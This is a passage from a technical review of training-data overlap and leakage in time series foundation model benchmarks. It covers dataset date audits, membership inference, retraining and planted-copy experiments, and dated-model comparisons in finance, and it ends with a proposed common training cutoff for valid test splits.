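Meyer and colleagues compared dates in the Monash collection, an archive of 30 datasets that researchers at Monash University assembled for testing global models. Many developers of foundation models have since trained on parts of it. The table lists dates for ten of the datasets, taken from Hugging Face's *Monash Time Series Forecasting Repository*, the code that loads the collection. The test windows are calculated from the horizons in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Monash Time Series Forecasting Repository*, assuming that each series runs to the last listed date.

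| Dataset | Dates | Test window |
|---|---|---|
| Sunspots | January 1818 to May 2020 | 2–31 May 2020 |
| Flow of the Saugeen River | 1915 to 1979 | 2–31 December 1979 |
| Births in the United States | 1969 to 1988 | 2–31 December 1988 |
| Pedestrians in Melbourne | May 2009 to April 2020 | 29–30 April 2020 |
| Oikolab weather, Melbourne | January 2010 to May 2021 | 30–31 May 2021 |
| Road traffic, San Francisco area | 2015 to 2016 | 30–31 December 2016 |
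| Temperature and rain, Australia | May 2015 to April 2017 | 28 March–26 April 2017 |
| Wikipedia page views | July 2015 to September 2017 | 14 July–10 September 2017 |
| Air quality, Beijing and London | January 2017 to March 2018 | 30–31 March 2018 |
| Covid-19 deaths | January to August 2020 | 22 July–20 August 2020 |

The loading code holds out the end of each series separately, so the collection has no global cutoff. Many of the overlaps are probably harmless. For example, the San Francisco traffic data falls within the period covered by the Wikipedia data, but page views would hardly help a model predict how full the roads were.

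The Melbourne pedestrian data are a more worrying case. *Melbourne Pedestrian Counts Dataset* (2020) contains hourly counts from 66 sensors up to 30 April 2020. *Oikolab Weather Dataset* (2021) contains eight hourly weather series from the Melbourne suburb of Clayton, from 1 January 2010 to 31 May 2021. The weather data therefore cover both days of the pedestrian test period, and rain plausibly reduces pedestrian counts. Meyer and colleagues report that the developers of the foundation models Moirai, Time-MoE, Sundial and Toto used both datasets.

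Meyer and colleagues call this potential leakage and did not measure any gain from it. To benefit, a model would have to store the weather of those two days in its parameters and then infer from pedestrian counts alone that it was forecasting those days. The Covid-19 data also cover the test window, and the pandemic affected how many people walked through the city. But Melbourne had been under restrictions for about a month by then, so the counts in the model's context already showed the drop in pedestrians.

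The second example from Meyer and colleagues is half-hourly electricity demand in five Australian states. They date the test window to April 2015 and place it inside a set of Australian weather records running from 1900 to 2021. The weather dates are doubtful because the archive's entry for the records, *Weather Dataset* (2020), gives no dates for them and was published in August 2020, before the supposed last observation. The loading code assigns a start date of 1 January 1900 to any series that lacks one, so the range may come from counting days forward from that placeholder.

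Other weather data support the example better. The Oikolab series include hourly temperatures throughout April 2015 for Melbourne, which is the capital of Victoria, one of the five states. Hot and cold weather raise electricity demand, so the link is plausible. The temperature and rain dataset in the table, which covers 422 Australian weather stations, begins on 2 May 2015, just after the test window. The April date depends on Meyer and colleagues' reading of the file, because *Australian Electricity Demand Dataset* (2021) gives no dates in its description.

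### Checking dates at the source

Meyer and colleagues also describe an overlap in the data for the foundation model Lag-Llama. Its developers pretrained it on air quality data from 12 Beijing districts and also used a separate Beijing record of PM2.5 (fine-particle pollution). Meyer and colleagues say this record comes from the airport and covers 2010 to 2013.

The original source, *Beijing PM2.5* (Chen, 2015), differs on both points. It states that the pollution readings come from the US Embassy and only the weather readings come from the airport, and that the record runs from 1 January 2010 to 31 December 2014. For the 12 sites, *Beijing Multi-Site Air Quality* (Chen, 2017) gives dates from 1 March 2013 to 28 February 2017.

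With these dates, the two records overlap for 22 months, compared with only 10 if the PM2.5 record had ended in December 2013. The correction strengthens the example, which was already more convincing than the Australian ones because both datasets measure the same pollutant in the same city. If a tester holds out the end of the PM2.5 record, the training data cover every hour of the test.

A third set of Beijing readings shows why the auditor should use the dates of the test window, not those of the whole dataset. *KDD Cup Dataset (with Missing Values)* (2020) has air quality data from 35 Beijing stations from 1 January 2017 to 31 March 2018. Comparing the whole datasets would produce a false alarm, because they overlap for 59 days but the KDD Cup test window begins 13 months after the 12-site data end.

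### Missing and placeholder dates

Some datasets have no dates. The Monash dataset cif_2016, for example, consists of 72 monthly banking series from a 2016 forecasting contest. It came without dates, and Meyer and colleagues' inventory lists it as starting in 1900. A ten-year series would then appear to end in 1909, and Step 3 would show no overlap with any modern dataset, even if the series really covered the 2008 financial crisis.

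A placeholder start date can also create a false overlap if the series is long enough, as may have happened with the Australian weather records. An auditor should therefore treat a start date of exactly 1 January 1900 as missing. Even without dates, a dataset published in 2016 cannot contain observations from 2020. If the test window is earlier than the publication date, the auditor has to count an undated dataset as a possible overlap. Listed dates can also be wrong, as the copied segments in M4 showed.

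### Renamed, rescaled and resampled copies

Copies can go unnoticed even when lists of datasets are complete, because some datasets have several names, such as "Electricity" and "ECL", and others are rescaled copies, which a comparison of values may miss. *Electricity Demand (Elecdemand) Dataset* (2020) contains 17,520 half-hourly values for Victoria in 2014. Meyer and colleagues identify it as part of the Australian electricity data, divided by 1,000, the factor between megawatts and gigawatts.

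The Solar data are harder to trace, because different groups copied different parts of the original at different frequencies:

- Amazon trained Chronos on solar power data from all US states, at five-minute and hourly intervals, taken directly from the original provider.
- GIFT-Eval uses only the Alabama data, at ten-minute, hourly, daily and weekly intervals, taken from another research group's repository.
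- The Monash collection has the Alabama data at ten-minute and weekly intervals, and the developers of Lag-Llama and TinyTimeMixers used this version for pretraining.

TiRex and Toto note the connection and exclude the dataset as a precaution. TiRex states that it was difficult to verify whether the versions were really identical. Sundial reports excluding overlaps with GIFT-Eval but does not list the datasets removed, so readers cannot check whether Solar was among them.

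Names can also produce false matches. Monash and another collection, GluonTS, each have a 2015 dataset of car rides and cite the same source. Meyer and colleagues found that one contains Lyft rides and the other Uber rides.

### Tracing datasets through 22 models

Meyer and colleagues studied 22 foundation models published at leading machine learning venues up to January 2026. For each model, they classified every dataset as used for pretraining only, for training and testing on different dates, or for zero-shot testing only. Of the 401 datasets, only about 24 (6 per cent) had never been used for training.

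Hyndman cites the 6 per cent figure as a reason for organisations to test models on their own data instead of relying on public leaderboards. The figure does not mean that 94 per cent of test results are contaminated, because a dataset counts as used even if the developer trained only on its early part and kept the later part for testing. A dataset that one developer used may also be new to another developer's model. The figure matters most for comparisons of many models, which need data that is new to all of them.

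The remaining 6 per cent may not provide a clean test. The study tracks who used each dataset, so a dataset that no developer trained on may still cover the same dates as hundreds that developers did train on.

This kind of tracing depends on developers describing their data. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) points out that many do not release their training datasets, so a tester may be unable to tell whether a model was trained on supposedly unused data. Partial descriptions also leave gaps. For example, *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data for Moirai 2 include internal operational records as well as public datasets.

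If a developer publishes nothing except a reliable training cutoff, the auditor can rule out overlap only for tests on data from after the cutoff.

### The same data at another frequency

Researchers disagree about whether hourly and daily versions of the same record count as separate data. According to Meyer and colleagues, the developers of TiRex, TimesFM and fev-bench are among those who treat the two versions as practically independent. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who built the TIME benchmark, also define them as distinct datasets, but they do so to organise their tasks, not to argue about leakage. The developers of the foundation models Moirai-MoE and FlowState take the opposite view, and designed their models to use patterns that recur across frequencies.

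Treating the versions as separate is defensible because they are very different inputs to a model. A context of 512 steps covers three weeks of hourly data but 17 months of daily data. A model that has memorised a run of hourly values cannot repeat it as a daily forecast.

Meyer and colleagues count training on one version and testing on the other as indirect leakage. They point to the high correlation between the two versions, and argue that a good foundation model should recognise the same trends and seasons at any resolution because developers promote the models for this ability. They do not provide an experiment that isolates the effect.

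Their rule is safer, especially when the training data have the higher frequency. A day's total demand is the sum of its 24 hourly values, so hourly training data contain all the information in the daily total. Daily training data contain less information about the hourly values, because a daily total leaves out how demand varied within the day. An auditor who compares dates does not need to settle the dispute, because both versions cover the same days and step 3 flags them either way.

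### Comparing values and correlations

When the training files are public, the auditor can check the values directly. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) looked for 300 windows of American rain-gauge data in the released training files for Chronos. One archive stores rainfall in tenths of a millimetre and the other in hundredths of an inch, so half an inch of rain appears as 127 in one and 50 in the other. After they converted the units, 299 windows matched on all 576 days, and the remaining window had one day missing from the training file.

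A match proves that the values are in the training files, although training may not have drawn every part of them. Absence is harder to prove, and Yang and colleagues relied on lists of datasets to conclude that other gauges' records were absent. They could not use matching on a well-known electricity dataset because they could not reproduce the Chronos version from the original archive.

Comparing every value in large collections is slow, so *QuitoBench* first narrowed the search when removing duplicates from its own data. It rescaled each series to a common mean and spread, shortened it to a fixed length and rounded the values to make a compact fingerprint. It then compared only series with similar fingerprints, and counted two as duplicates if their correlation exceeded 0.99 over the dates they shared.

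This procedure catches rescaled copies but can miss others. Elecdemand, for example, copies one year of a longer record, so its fingerprint would probably differ from that of the full record. The comparison over shared dates would also miss copies with the wrong dates, like many of those in M4.

Correlation can also help with step 4 by measuring how closely a test series follows related training series that are not copies. For gauges outside the Chronos training data, Yang and colleagues correlated each window with the records of the five nearest training gauges over the same dates and kept the highest value. The median was 0.630, which means a typical window shared about 40 per cent of its variance (0.630 squared) with a single neighbouring gauge, so the training data contained a good deal of information about the same storms.

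Most test windows are much shorter than 576 days, and short windows make correlations less reliable. Pedestrian counts and temperature both tend to rise in the afternoon, so they will correlate over almost any two days, even if they are otherwise unrelated. The auditor should subtract the usual value for each hour, then check whether unusually warm hours were also unusually busy. With only 48 hours of data, even that correlation could easily be a coincidence, so a longer period around the test window gives a better estimate.

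### Inferring membership from how a model adapts

TSFMAudit uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether it was trained on a given dataset, so auditors need access to the model but not to its training data. Li, Xie and colleagues fine-tune the model on the suspect dataset for ten passes and record how it changes. They expect a model that has already trained on the data to improve quickly while its parameters change very little. A low error is poor evidence of earlier training, because a model can easily forecast a smooth seasonal series it has never seen.

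After pass t they calculate

dₜ = (ℓ₀ − ℓₜ) ÷ ℓ₀ and aₜ = dₜ ÷ wₜ

where ℓ₀ is the model's error before fine-tuning, ℓₜ is its error after pass t, and wₜ is the distance its parameters have moved. The ratio aₜ is the adaptation efficiency. If the error falls from 0.50 to 0.40, dₜ is 0.2. A model whose parameters moved by 0.1 has an efficiency of 2, and one whose parameters moved by 0.4 has an efficiency of 0.5.

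A model may also adapt quickly because the dataset is easy, so the researchers compare it with four reference forecasters that had no previous training on time series: two small neural networks, a combination of classical methods, and a model pretrained on photographs. A logistic regression turns the comparisons into a probability that the dataset was in the training data. The researchers set the threshold at the highest score of any supposedly clean dataset in their calibration data, to avoid false accusations.

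In tests on six foundation models and 137 datasets, the best version of the method had a balanced accuracy of 0.603. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of contaminated and clean datasets that the method classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, was 0.125. Macro-F1, which averages a combined measure of precision and recall over the two classes, was 0.521. These scores were higher than those of the simpler methods tested, such as looking only at the initial error, but they are too low for the method to reliably determine whether a single dataset is contaminated.

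Li, Xie and colleagues then applied the method to the 50 datasets in TIME, which they assumed to be clean because Qiao and colleagues had assembled them after the models' release. The method classified 97.33 per cent of the 300 pairs of model and dataset as clean, but a method that classified every pair as clean would have scored 100 per cent. The researchers take the result as support for the claim that TIME is free of leakage, but this reasoning is circular because the test assumed that the datasets were clean.

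A clean verdict is only weak evidence that a dataset was not in the training data. If the method clears 97 per cent of clean datasets, a balanced accuracy of 0.603 implies that it catches only about 24 per cent of contaminated ones. A clean verdict would then lower a 50 per cent chance that a dataset was in the training data to about 44 per cent.

The true accuracy is uncertain because the researchers had to take their labels from developers' documentation. They labelled a dataset clean if they found no statement that the developer had used it, which does not prove that it was absent from the training data. Some positive labels may be wrong too. For example, the researchers list a daily version of Solar as part of TiRex's training data, although Meyer and colleagues report that the TiRex team excluded Solar as a precaution.

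The method also worked about as well on rescaled copies, with an average Matthews correlation of 0.128 across the models. This is less impressive because the procedure already rescales every window before fine-tuning. The result does not show that the method can recognise a copy at a different frequency.

Even a correct "clean" verdict rules out only direct leakage, because Li, Xie and colleagues define contamination as the presence of the test series itself in the training data. A model trained on the Oikolab weather data but not on the Melbourne pedestrian counts would correctly be judged clean on the pedestrian data, even though its training data cover both test days. TIME has the same limitation, since newly assembled datasets can still contain observations from old dates.

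## How much overlap changes the scores of released and dated models

Training a model twice, with and without the data that overlap the test set, is the most direct way to measure how much the overlap changes its scores. Few groups can afford this for a foundation model, so most of the evidence comes from comparing a released model's scores on series inside and outside its training data, or from families of dated models, in which each model's training data end in a different year.

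### Moirai with and without the test datasets

Salesforce developed Moirai, so it could retrain the model. The original training collection, LOTSA, included several datasets that Aksu and colleagues later chose for GIFT-Eval. They trained new versions of Moirai in three sizes on a corpus without those datasets and compared them with the originals. The comparison tests direct leakage, so it provides a rough reference point for judging how much weaker forms of overlap affect scores.

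The table shows results for Seattle road traffic at five-minute intervals. It uses the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a probabilistic forecast falls from the outcome. Aksu and colleagues divided each model's score by that of the seasonal naïve forecast. Lower values are better.

| Model size and version | 4 hours ahead | 40 hours ahead | 60 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
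| **Small**, original | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| **Small**, retrained | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| **Base**, original | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| **Base**, retrained | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| **Large**, original | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| **Large**, retrained | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

At 40 hours, leakage halved the large model's error but reduced the small model's by only 7 per cent. This fits the general finding that larger models memorise more.

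Most of the other datasets show a much smaller effect. At the shortest horizon, the original model scored better in 11 of 27 comparisons (nine test sets at three model sizes), worse in 9, and the same to two decimal places in 7. Aksu and colleagues conclude that leakage helps in most cases, and more at longer horizons, but the large gains at longer horizons come from only two transport datasets.

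One of these is the hourly version of the M_DENSE dataset. At the longest horizon, the original large model scored 0.21 and the retrained one 0.45. But the retrained base model scored 0.26, so a large part of the gap comes from the retrained large model doing unusually badly. On the daily version of the dataset, the original models did worse than the retrained ones at all three sizes.

Removing whole datasets from the corpus did more than reduce leakage. It also left the new models with less traffic data of any kind to train on, which may be part of why they forecast the Seattle data worse. Aksu and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Their results show that direct leakage can greatly improve scores on some data, but not how much it improves them on average.

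### Rain gauges inside and outside the Chronos corpus

Yang and colleagues measured direct leakage in a released model, Chronos, without retraining it. Its training data include daily rainfall from one group of American weather stations, but not from other stations in the same national network. The researchers compared how well Chronos forecast rainfall at the two groups of stations over the same years, 2010 to 2014.

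The researchers used the 299 windows from 258 gauges that they had matched with the training files, and 300 windows from 282 gauges outside the corpus. A typical outside gauge is 39 kilometres from the nearest gauge in the corpus, so the same storms often reached both. Each window has 512 days of context followed by 64 days to forecast. They tested four sizes of Chronos, from 20 million to 709 million parameters.

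They scored the forecasts by cross-entropy, summed over the 64 days and an end marker, because the MASE barely differed between models. About 73 per cent of days were dry, so every model's median forecast was usually zero. The smallest model had exactly the same MASE as each larger one on at least 97 per cent of windows.

Chronos had higher cross-entropy on gauges in its training corpus than on gauges outside it at every model size, whereas memorisation should have made it lower. For the model with 46 million parameters, the average was 139.7 nats (units of cross-entropy using natural logarithms) inside the corpus and 134.7 outside. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the inside-minus-outside difference runs from −5.65 to 16.05 nats. The data are therefore still compatible with cross-entropy being up to 5.65 nats lower inside the corpus, or 4.2 per cent of the outside average.

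### Adjusting for difficulty

The gauges in the corpus might simply have recorded rainfall that is harder to forecast, which could hide a benefit from memorisation. Yang and colleagues measured difficulty without using any model:

d = (mean daily rainfall over the 64 forecast days) ÷ (mean day-to-day change over the context)

The MASE of a forecast of no rain was about 5 per cent higher for the gauges in the corpus. One possible reason is that the climatology network chose stations for their long records and even spacing, which may favour places with less predictable rain.

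The researchers then fitted the regression

CE = α + β · (1 if the gauge is in the corpus, otherwise 0) + γd + ε

where CE is a window's cross-entropy and β is the gap that remains between gauges of equal difficulty. For the 46-million-parameter model, β was 3.15 nats, with an interval from −6.46 to 12.89. The largest advantage compatible with the data is 6.46 nats, or 4.8 per cent of 134.65. This limit is looser than the unadjusted 4.2 per cent because the adjustment moved the whole interval towards a benefit from leakage.

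Across the four models, the limit was 4.8 to 5.2 per cent. It rose to between 5.2 and 5.7 per cent when the researchers resampled nearby gauges together to account for storms that hit several gauges at once. A limit of about 5 to 6 per cent does not rule out a modest gain. Over the whole forecast, 6.46 nats is about 0.1 nats per step, which would mean roughly 10 per cent more probability on the values that occurred.

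The adjustment assumes that cross-entropy rises linearly with difficulty and that the groups do not differ in other relevant ways. Three other measures of difficulty gave lower limits, of 0.8 to 3.3 per cent.

### Models that never saw the gauges

Yang and colleagues also ran a check that does not require measuring difficulty, using five models whose published lists of training data do not include the gauges: two versions each of Moirai and TimesFM, and Lag-Llama. If Chronos did better on the corpus gauges because it had memorised them, the gap between the two groups of gauges should differ for these models.

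The results were similar, with all five models also doing worse on the corpus gauges. To compare models with different loss functions, the researchers divided each model's gap by the standard deviation of its loss. The average gap for Chronos was 0.026 standard deviations lower than for the other models, with an interval for the difference of −0.122 to 0.070. For the 46-million-parameter model, this difference is equivalent to a 1.2 per cent advantage in cross-entropy, and the largest advantage within the interval is 5.8 per cent.

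This control assumes that all the models respond similarly to whatever makes a gauge difficult. That may not hold for TimesFM, because difficulty explains 71 per cent of the variation in its loss, compared with 6 to 21 per cent for the others. But the two methods give nearly the same limit despite relying on different assumptions.

### What the rain-gauge study could detect

The study could not reliably detect a gain of 5 per cent, even though its limit is 5 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. The standard error of the unadjusted difference is about 5.5 nats, so the gap would have to be about 15.5 nats, or 11.5 per cent of the outside average. The limit is lower than this only because the observed difference was in the opposite direction from the one leakage would produce.

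Both groups of gauges also share their dates and many storms with the training data, which include ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a global grid. If this overlap helped Chronos forecast both groups equally, the comparison would not show it. The study therefore puts a limit on how large the extra benefit from training on the gauge itself could be, but does not show how much the shared dates helped.

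The benefit of overlap is hard to measure in a released model because few public series are unconnected to the training period.

### Why rainfall after the release was a poor comparison

Yang and colleagues collected 1,055 windows of rainfall from the outside gauges, starting in June 2024. Chronos cannot have trained on these windows because they were recorded after it was built. They decided against the alternative of measuring leakage by comparing the old windows with these newer ones.

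Before running any model, the researchers set a rule for deciding whether two groups of windows were similar enough to compare. They calculated simple properties of the raw rainfall, such as the share of dry days and the correlation between one day and the next. They then measured how well each property alone separated the groups, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a random window from one group has a higher value than a random window from the other. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the property does not separate the groups, and they allowed at most 0.60.

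The inside and outside gauges from 2010 to 2014 passed, with a highest value of 0.535. The new windows narrowly failed against both groups, at 0.602 and 0.607. The rainfall pattern at the same stations was somewhat different a decade later.

Chronos also scored better on the new rainfall. The 46-million-parameter model's cross-entropy was 10.2 nats lower on it than on the older windows from the outside gauges, about twice the difference between the inside and outside groups. This is more likely because the later rainfall was easier to forecast than because the model forecasts data it has never seen better than data from its training period. Such a difference in difficulty would hide an effect of a few per cent.

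### Planting copies in the training data

To find out how much exposure a model needs before it memorises a series, Yang and colleagues planted rainfall windows in a training corpus and trained released models on it further. The windows came from stations that they had not used in the first study. The corpus held 8,000 background windows and copies based on 180 planted windows, in three forms:

- **Exact copies** repeat the window unchanged.
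- **Near-duplicates** have a correlation of 0.99 with the window, but the window itself never appears.
- **Blends** mix the window with another one, giving it a weight of 30 to 70 per cent. Chronos's developers mixed series in a similar way to create extra training data.

The researchers planted between 1 and 32 copies of each window in the corpus and trained each model on it ten times, so each window appeared between 10 and 320 times in training. Because all the models improved at forecasting rainfall in general, the researchers counted a planted window as memorised only if its forecast improved more than the forecasts for 400 similar windows outside the corpus.

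The researchers planted ten windows for each form and number of copies. They counted an effect as detectable if at least four of the ten showed a larger improvement than 95 per cent of the comparison windows, or if the average improvement was significantly larger than in the comparison windows. The table gives the smallest number of exposures at which either test detected an effect in the main experiment.

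| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | None | None |
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 20 | None | None |
| TimesFM 1.0, 200 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0, 500 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Moirai, small | None | None | None |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | None | 10, but not at higher doses |

The result for blends in Lag-Llama is probably chance, since more exposure should not make an effect disappear. A second experiment scored the models after every pass through the corpus. The larger Chronos model memorised exact copies after 8 exposures and TimesFM 1.0 after 9. Neither showed a detectable effect after one exposure, but a small effect could have gone unnoticed with only ten windows.

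These thresholds help to explain why the first study found so little. Yang and colleagues estimate from the published training procedure that each day of a gauge's record appeared in only about 1.2 unmixed training examples for Chronos, plus about six blended ones. A particular 576-day window had about one chance in 551 of appearing whole. The smaller Chronos model's cross-entropy was 2.2 per cent lower on exact copies than on the comparison windows after 10 exposures, and 17 per cent lower after 20.

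The experiment also made memorisation easier than it is in ordinary pretraining. Planted copies made up 19 per cent of the corpus, and the models trained on them last, so no later training could overwrite them. The thresholds in ordinary pretraining are therefore probably higher, though nobody has tested this. The results also do not carry over to language models, for which Yang and colleagues cite evidence that a single copy of a test set in the training data measurably lowers cross-entropy.

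Ordinary methods of detecting memorisation gave results consistent with these. Four scores based on the model's loss did no better than chance at separating the gauges inside the Chronos corpus from those outside, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.50. On exact copies with 320 exposures, all four had AUROCs of at least 0.99. The distance that a model's parameters move during fine-tuning, one of the signals in TSFMAudit, followed the same pattern.

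### Why TimesFM behaved differently

TimesFM was the only family that clearly benefited from both near-duplicates and blends. Yang and colleagues suggest that its loss function may be the reason. That loss measures the distance between forecasts and outcomes, so a model that has stored a similar series can do well by reproducing roughly the same values. Chronos is instead trained to put probability on the correct bin, and a close value may fall in a different bin.

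The researchers did not test this explanation, and the loss function cannot account for every difference between the families. When they scored Moirai's forecasts with TimesFM's loss, they still found no memorisation of exact copies. They also trained TimesFM with a learning rate ten times lower than the one they used for Chronos, so the thresholds reflect each model's training as well as its design.

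TimesFM's result matters for indirect leakage, because near-duplicates and blends are forms of it. TimesFM 1.0's developers also trained it on several passes over their corpus, so its ordinary training is closer to the planted doses than Chronos's is. But a correlation of 0.99 is much higher than the typical 0.63 between an outside rain gauge and its best-matching neighbour. The experiment shows that TimesFM can learn from very similar series, but not whether it gains from loosely related ones.

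### Swapping dated models in finance

Testing the effect of shared dates requires models whose training data end at different times. For *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025), Rahimikia, Ni and Wang trained five small models from scratch, three based on Chronos and two on TimesFM, and repeated the training with data ending in each successive year. One set of models used daily returns on American shares, another used returns from around the world, and a third added series for factors, which are groups of shares with a common characteristic.

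In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen and colleagues used these models to forecast monthly stock market returns in the United States and 13 other countries. They forecast average returns in excess of a risk-free interest rate over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. For a forecast starting in 2010, the point-in-time model is trained on data up to December 2009. They replaced it with models trained on data up to the end of 2010, 2011 and 2012 and kept the input the same, so only the parameters could contain information about the future.

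The point-in-time models had some forecasting skill. For the American market, the smallest Chronos model had a mean squared error 3.45 per cent lower at one month and 15.12 per cent lower at six months than a forecast equal to the average of all past returns.

With models trained only on American shares, later training data usually made the American forecasts worse. The point-in-time version had a lower error than the average of the three later versions in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four horizons, and the median difference was 5.94 per cent of the historical-average forecast's error. At six months, for example, on the months that all versions had in common, the smallest Chronos model beat the historical average by 17.44 per cent with point-in-time training, and by 12.77, 4.86 and 6.91 per cent with one, two and three more years of training data.

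All 20 combinations cover the same market over the same 252 months, so 18 out of 20 is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues give confidence intervals for 24 comparisons from two of the models. By both of their methods, the forecast tested was clearly worse than the point-in-time forecast in 8 comparisons and clearly better in none, and the other 16 were inconclusive.

Retraining alone does not explain why forecasts got worse when the training data ran past the forecast origin. Rahimikia and colleagues trained each year's version separately, so any change of model might have made the forecasts worse. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing two one-year updates. Moving from a model one year out of date to the point-in-time model reduced the American error by an average of 0.72 percentage points, again measured against the historical-average forecast. Adding another year,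 which took the training data past the forecast origin, raised it by 5.65 points.

The researchers also used single fixed models throughout the test period. The models trained up to 2009 trailed the point-in-time forecasts by a median of 7.37 points in the years their training covered and 1.53 points in later years. If they had memorised the returns, they should have done best in the years they were trained on.

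### Markets that were absent from the training data

The forecasts for the other 13 countries test indirect leakage on its own. Models trained only on American shares had no returns from those markets in their training data, but American prices reflect many of the same crises and interest-rate changes. Here too, training on later data made the forecasts worse. The median across the 13 markets favoured the point-in-time model in all 20 combinations, and the overall median difference was 5.19 points.

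Results were mixed for models with broader training data. The table gives the median effect of replacing the point-in-time model with later ones, in percentage points of the historical-average forecast's error. Positive numbers mean later training data helped.

| Training data | American market | Combinations with a gain | Other 13 markets | Combinations with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American shares | −5.94 | 2 of 20 | −5.19 | 0 of 20 |
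| Global shares | +1.37 | 12 of 20 | −0.16 | 9 of 20 |
| Global shares and factors | −3.64 | 7 of 20 | +0.35 | 11 of 20 |

The gains with global training may partly reflect a weaker starting point, since a less accurate model has more room to improve. Point-in-time models trained on American shares alone were the most accurate in 16 of the 20 American combinations and 17 of the 20 for the other markets combined. Global training also changed several things at once. For the other 13 countries, for example, it added returns from the test market itself as well as from its neighbours.

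### When a changed forecast is a better one

Later training data changed the forecasts considerably. For the larger TimesFM model, adding training data from the first year after the origin reversed the predicted direction of the American market in 27.9 per cent of months. Chen and colleagues used an identity to show why such large changes can fail to improve the forecasts.

Let e be the original error, the outcome minus the forecast, and let D be the change in the forecast. The new error is e − D, so the squared error falls by

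e² − (e − D)² = 2eD − D²

Averaged over many forecasts, the new model is more accurate only if

mean(2eD) > mean(D²)

The left side is large when the changes move forecasts towards the outcomes. The right side is a penalty for moving at all, whatever the direction. Suppose a model forecasts a return of 1 per cent and the outcome is 3 per cent, so e = 2:

- A change of D = +1 gives 2 × 2 × 1 − 1² = 3, and the squared error falls from 4 to 1.
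- A change of D = −1 gives 2 × 2 × (−1) − 1² = −5, and the squared error rises from 4 to 9.

A model that makes one right change and one wrong change raises the mean squared error by 1, so changes that are right only half the time increase the error.

The same condition can be written in terms of two ratios. Let r be the typical size of the changes divided by the typical size of the original errors, both as root mean squares. Let κ measure how well the two line up, on a scale from −1 to 1:

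κ = mean(eD) ÷ √[mean(e²) · mean(D²)]

Dividing the average reduction in squared error by mean(e²) gives 2κr − r², which is positive only if κ > r/2, so larger changes need a higher κ to reduce the error.

With American training data, the changes to the American forecasts had an r of 0.273, so κ had to exceed 0.137, but it was −0.014. In the other markets, κ had to exceed 0.156 and was 0.024. Changes based on knowledge of the outcomes would move the forecasts towards those outcomes and give a clearly positive κ. These changes were almost unrelated to the errors, so there is little sign that the later models used what happened next. When the researchers instead replaced the point-in-time model with one trained a year less, κ was 0.136 in the United States, just above its threshold of 0.133.

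This does not show that later training is harmless in general. The models were trained on daily returns for individual companies but tested on forecasting monthly returns for a whole market. To exploit a memorised crash, a model would have to identify the period from the market's past monthly returns and then calculate the market's return from the returns of many companies. A model trained and tested at the same frequency might exploit such a memory much more easily.

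### Language models with yearly cutoffs

In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) did find a gain from later training data, though they used language models instead of forecasting models. They trained 12 models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens of web text, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They asked the models to classify 61,290 news headlines about companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price, and compared the answers with the next day's returns.

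In the fair version of the test, each year's headlines were rated by the model with a cutoff in the previous year. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points (0.283 percentage points) higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the difference rose to 33.0 basis points. The Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of a trading strategy based on the ratings also rose, from 3.20 to 3.65.

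Yan and colleagues emphasise a larger number, a look-ahead premium of 26.4 basis points. They regressed returns on both the fair rating and the difference between the 2024 model's rating and the fair one. The premium is the return associated with one standard deviation of that difference, and it was highly significant.

The premium is weaker evidence of look-ahead than it appears. If two language models make errors on different headlines, one model's ratings could add useful information to the other's even without look-ahead. The rise from 28.3 to 33.0, about 17 per cent, is easier to interpret because it compares the two ratings directly.

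Some of that gain might come from later models being better at reading. Yan and colleagues think this unlikely because every model was trained on a similar amount of text. But the 2013 model averaged 39.4 on general language tests and the 2024 model averaged 41.8, so the later model may be slightly more capable. The gain also varied between families of dated language models. The ratings of a 4-billion-parameter family improved from 29.6 to 32.7 basis points with later training, while the ChronoGPT family showed no such gain in the regression.

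### Why the two finance studies disagree

The input is probably the most important difference. A headline names a company and an event, and a language model may have been trained on later articles about both. A series of monthly returns has no names or dates, so a forecasting model would have to identify the period from the numbers alone. The language models are also much larger. Yan and colleagues' models have 1.3 billion parameters, while the two dated TimesFM models have 8 million and 20 million.

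News is also repeated. Many web pages may describe the same profit warning and its effect on the share price, giving a language model several chances to learn the outcome. The planted rainfall experiment suggests that repetition matters a lot for numerical models too.

The studies also measured success differently, but this probably explains little of their disagreement. Yan and colleagues regressed returns on the ratings, which rescales the ratings to match the outcomes. A later model therefore gains if its ratings line up better with returns, however large its changes are. The forecasting models faced a harder test because squared error penalises large changes. But even if Chen and colleagues had scaled every change to the best possible size, squared error would have fallen by only κ², or less than 0.2 per cent at the values they report for the later models.

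Small gains are easier to detect with 61,290 headlines than with 252 months of returns for one market. But a shortage of data would make a gain hard to see, and Chen and colleagues mostly found losses. They suggest the losses may arise because patterns from later years fit earlier markets less well. This problem is probably smaller for headlines, because a profit warning was bad news in both 2014 and 2024.

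## What a valid split requires

In the stock market study, training on data from after the forecast origin usually made the forecasts worse, but a tester cannot know beforehand whether it will help or harm a particular model. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* therefore judges whether a past forecast is valid by its dates, regardless of its score.

### One cutoff for every model

Meyer and colleagues propose that the tester find the latest training cutoff among all the models in a comparison and use only test values from after that date. For three models with cutoffs c₁, c₂ and c₃,

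C = max(c₁, c₂, c₃)

and the first test value comes from the day after C.

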